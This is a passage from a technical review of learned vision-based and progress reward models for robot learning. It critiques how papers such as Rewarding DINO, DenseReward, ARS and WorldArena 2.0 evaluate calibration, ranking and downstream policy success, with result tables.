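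Rocamonde and colleagues overstate the case when they say that the quality of the optimal policy for the CLIP reward depends entirely on this correlation. If some odd posture has a higher CLIP reward than kneeling, the policy will adopt it no matter how far apart the averages are, just as the policy trained on Mirage went to the false goal.

Their own results show that the distance is a limited predictor of whether training will succeed. They compared four CLIP models of different sizes on the kneeling task. The distance to the human labels fell steadily as the models grew, but policies trained on the three smaller models never succeeded, while those trained on the largest always did. The distance ranked the best model first but did not indicate how low it had to be for a policy to succeed. This may be partly because the images came from a training run with the largest model. Such images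 would rarely include postures that only a smaller model rewards by mistake, but a policy trained on that model would find them.

### What progress labels assume

A goal indicator gives 0 both to a robot that drops the cup just short of the shelf and to one that never moves. Many newer reward models therefore predict progress, a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the task is complete. A simulator can often compute progress from object positions, but for real videos someone has to supply the labels. The easiest label to produce is elapsed time, which gives frame 30 of a successful 100-frame demonstration a progress of 0.3.

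*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field and objects to labeling progress by elapsed time, because real progress is uneven. Suppose a robot spends 40 of 100 frames aligning a peg with a hole and two frames pushing it in. Labels based on elapsed time assign 0.4 of the progress to the alignment and only 0.02 to the insertion. If the robot drops the peg and has to fetch it, the label keeps rising even though the robot has lost progress.

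Demonstration datasets also contain few failed attempts, so a model has few examples to learn what a missed grasp looks like. Researchers make artificial failures by cutting successful videos short, reversing them or pairing them with the wrong instruction. Zhang and colleagues warn that physically implausible failures can introduce artefacts that a policy might exploit. A single image can also fail to show how much of the task is complete. When a robot has to move several objects, picking up the second looks much like picking up the first.

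The survey also distinguishes a calibrated reward, which gives 0.6 when 60% of the task is complete, from a useful one, which helps to train a better policy. A reward that always equals half the true progress is badly calibrated but still ranks states correctly. An accurate estimate can be useless for control if it takes too long to compute at every step. Prediction error measures calibration, rank correlation measures ordering, and only training or control tests usefulness, so a reward model can pass one test and fail another.

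### Ranking states, then training from scratch

One way around unreliable labels is to copy a reward that a simulator already has. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rewarding DINO* for 24 simulated robot-arm tasks, mainly from Meta-World+, which builds on the benchmark whose two reward versions had caused confusion. Their model receives two camera images and a written instruction. They kept an existing image network with 21 million parameters fixed and trained only a small network on top of it. The data contained 770 trajectories of both expert and random behaviour, so it included many states that demonstrations would miss.

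The model was trained on pairs of states from the same task, with the kind of cross-entropy loss that preference methods apply to pairs of clips. The labels contain only the order of the two rewards, and Krack and colleagues argue that order matters more than scale. But ordering states correctly does not guarantee ordering policies correctly. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and an agent can either stay in place for a reward of 0.3 per step or take ten unrewarded steps to a place where the reward is 1 per step. Staying has a return of 3 and moving about 3.5. If the model assigns 0.5 to the first place and the correct reward to every other state, the order of the states is unchanged, but staying now has the higher return, at 5.

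On new trajectories from the training tasks, the model correctly ranked more than 80% of pairs whose rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the task's range. Accuracy fell for larger differences. Krack and colleagues explain that their expert switches to random actions once it has solved a task, so the reward can drop sharply between two almost identical images, for example when an object slips from the gripper. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the best camera setup and wording for each task. Kendall's tau within episodes was also much lower for random behaviour than for expert behaviour, and a policy learning from scratch starts by acting randomly.

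The model did worse on closing a drawer, a task it had not trained on, although it had trained on opening one. Pairwise accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, which is practically chance, and tau fell from 0.82 to 0.47. Krack and colleagues attribute the drop to the reference reward, which is mostly binary for this task while the model's scores change gradually. This may explain part of the drop, but their accuracy counts only pairs whose reference rewards differ, and a gradual score that peaked when the drawer closed should rank most of those correctly.

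They then trained policies from scratch on eight of the training tasks, for up to a million steps each. The reward was the simulator's success signal plus potential shaping, with the model's score as the potential Φ. They counted a task as solved once the policy succeeded in all ten evaluation runs. The success signal alone was enough for some tasks, such as closing a window. Most tasks were solvable only with the learned shaping or the simulator's dense reward, and no policy solved the assembly task under any reward.

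This is good evidence that the scores can guide a policy that starts with random behaviour. However, errors in the scores do limited harm in this test, because the true success signal still defines the goal and the scores are used only for potential-based shaping. A wrongly high score would slow training but would not make the wrong behaviour optimal, though this holds only approximately with camera images, since something relevant may be out of view. Someone without a success detector would have to train on the scores alone, which remains untested.

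### Prediction error and a control test

In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) addressed the shortage of failure examples by staging failures in a simulator. An automated arm reaches for, grasps, lifts, moves and places an object. To cause failures, they shifted the grasp target so that the gripper missed the object, switched off collision avoidance, or rotated the arm at random while it carried the object so that the object fell. The progress label rises through the phases and declines after a collision, missed grasp or drop. The dataset has about 27,000 episodes, including trajectories from three other collections.

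DenseReward was made by training Qwen3-VL-4B, a general vision-language model, to predict these labels from the current image and two earlier ones. This training reduced the model's mean absolute error from 0.289 to 0.081. The best of the four general models tested, Molmo2-4B, had an error of 0.282. DenseReward's error rose to 0.131 when its training data included no failed trajectories.

A constant prediction would have been a useful control. If the labels were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 would give an error of 0.25, lower than that of any of the four general models. DenseReward's error on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings, was 0.259. The labels are probably not evenly spread, so the constant's actual error could be higher or lower. The comparison also favours DenseReward because it is the only model trained on this labelling scheme. With evenly spread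 labels, a reward equal to half the true progress would also have an error of 0.25, even though its ranking would be perfect.

In the control test, which doesn't depend on the labels, the simulator tries 28 possible actions from the same state at each step. The reward model scores the resulting images, and the robot takes the highest-scoring action. Fang and colleagues measured how close the gripper came to the target object, so a smaller distance is better.

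| Reward model | Prediction error | Can | Cup | Lemon | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 0.275 | 0.199 | 0.307 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.230 | 0.314 | 0.270 | 0.317 | 0.300 |
| DenseReward | 0.081 | 0.219 | 0.181 | 0.288 | 0.229 |

DenseReward does best on both measures, but RoboReward-8B has a lower prediction error than RoboReward-4B and does worse at control. This reversal is weak evidence, since it comes almost entirely from the can and the distances have no error bars. The test is also limited to approaching an object. If the distances are in metres, which would fit the robot's steps of 0.05, even DenseReward left the gripper about 23 cm away on average. A reward can apparently have a small average error and still distinguish poorly between neighbouring positions, which a robot must tell apart to choose its next move.

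Fang and colleagues also trained policies with the predicted progress as an extra reward. In simulation, they added it after every five actions with a weight of 5 divided by the maximum episode length. The progress terms therefore total at most 1, the same as the reward for success, so a failed attempt cannot receive more than a successful one. Unlike potential shaping, this reward gives a robot credit for waiting near the goal, so with little discounting it could favour finishing late. Success rates in simulation matched or exceeded those with the success signal alone. On a real robot, with ten trials per policy, the extra reward raised the number of successes from six to eight at stacking cups and from four to seven at putting a ball in a basket.

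### Selecting actions from a fixed set of rollouts

To remove variation in what each policy explores during training, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, gave every reward model the same recordings. A fixed policy produced 4,096 rollouts on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated multi-stage tasks, and 1,892 of the rollouts failed. For each reward model, the researchers kept the ten-action sequences over which predicted progress rose. They then trained copies of the same starting policy to imitate the selected actions, using the same training schedule.

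Their own system, ARS, uses a general vision-language model without training it on rewards. One agent watches a recording and lists the events in it. Another inspects the relevant clips, corrects the list and draws a progress curve. ARS uses later frames to judge earlier ones, so it can score recordings but cannot reward a robot while it acts.

Hu and colleagues also tested the rankings on 500 simpler videos in which a robot moves one of two objects. They measured the rank correlation between predicted progress and time when the instruction was correct. When the instruction named the other object, predicted progress should never rise, so they measured the share of each video for which it didn't.

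| Selection by | Correlation with time | No false progress | Actions kept | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all actions) | – | – | 100% | 44.2% |
| LRM | 0.828 | 0.893 | 13.7% | 38.6% |
| R²VLM | 0.916 | 0.184 | 13.6% | 41.5% |
| TOPReward, 8B | 0.930 | 0.368 | 77.0% | 43.1% |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.902 | 0.361 | 52.6% | 44.8% |
| Robometer | 0.983 | 0.240 | 89.5% | 46.8% |
| TOPReward, 32B | 0.945 | 0.383 | 67.9% | 47.6% |
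| ARS | 0.995 | 0.918 | 66.9% | 57.9% |
| Success label | – | – | 38.5% | 52.6% |
| ARS with success label | – | – | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| Simulator's own progress | – | – | 57.2% | 66.5% |

Robometer's predictions correlate almost perfectly with time, but it predicts progress three quarters of the time even when the robot is moving the wrong object. On LIBERO-Long it predicted progress nearly everywhere, so it filtered out little and the policy hardly improved. LRM, by contrast, predicts little false progress because it seldom predicts any progress. In the correctly labelled videos, where the robot was always advancing, its predictions rose only 16% of the time.

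Across the seven reward models, correlation with time is a good guide to the order of the policies, with a rank correlation of 0.86, compared with only 0.32 for the measure of false progress. But it is a poor guide to the size of the differences. For example, Robometer trails ARS by only 0.012 in correlation with time but by 11 percentage points in policy success. The evidence is also limited because the videos and the policies involve different tasks and the comparison covers only seven models.

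Training on every action from successful rollouts, with no progress model, gave 52.6%, better than all the reward models except ARS. A new progress reward therefore needs to beat both the success label and unfiltered imitation. Successful rollouts made up 54% of the recordings but contained only 38.5% of the actions, so filtering by the success label discards most of the actions. ARS can keep the useful parts of failed attempts, which probably explains why combining it with the success label added almost ten points.

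The simulator's own progress provides an upper baseline. ARS achieved 61% of that baseline's gain, or 81% with success labels. Hu and colleagues did not report a negative control that kept the same number of actions at random. The 32-billion-parameter TOPReward is a partial substitute, since it kept about as many actions as ARS but its policy did ten points worse.

This comparison is fairer than most, but it tests only a narrow use of the learned reward. Only the direction of each change in progress matters, so calibration has no effect. The policy imitates recorded actions and never searches for high rewards, so mistakenly high rewards outside the recordings would do no harm here, though they could badly mislead a policy that explores.

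Selecting actions with ARS also worked on a real robot that fastens three screws. Training on demonstrations alone gave a success rate of 58%. Adding all the recorded rollouts lowered this to 50.5%, while adding only the actions ARS selected raised it to 72%. Each figure comes from 200 trials of a single training run.

### Changing the reward in a comparison of world models

Vision-based rewards also affect comparisons of world models. A world model is a network that predicts the camera images that will follow a robot's actions, so researchers can train a policy in it instead of in a simulator. It does not output object positions, so the reward has to be computed from the images, and a poorly chosen reward might make a worse world model look better.

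Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*, checked this with seven world models, two tasks and three rewards. The rewards were a visual model adapted to simulator data, the verdict of a general vision-language model, and similarity to an image of the goal. They ran every trained policy in the simulator and counted successes. The table averages the results over the seven world models.

| Training | Ringing a bell | Adjusting a bottle |
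|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| World model, adapted visual reward | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| World model, goal-image similarity | 60.7% | 60.9% |
| World model, vision-language model | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Simulator with its own reward | 87.3% | 78.9% |

The best world model for each task stayed the same under all three rewards. Jin and colleagues report rank correlations between 0.706 and 0.957 and call the ranking robust. This seems right for the top model in each task but less so for the others. Correlations calculated separately for each task from the published success rates are at least 0.93 for the bell but between 0.64 and 0.79 for the bottle. With the vision-language reward, five of the seven bottle results are within 2.4 points of one another, and each comes from a single seed, so their order could easily be due to chance. The researchers also report the best score reached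 during training, which can only be identified with the simulator's success check.

The choice of reward had a large effect on some results. In RoboScape, one of the world models, switching from the adapted visual reward to the vision-language model lowered success at ringing the bell from 69% to 55%. In a rough comparison of the rewards, the adapted visual reward produced the best policy in 11 of the 14 combinations of world model and task.
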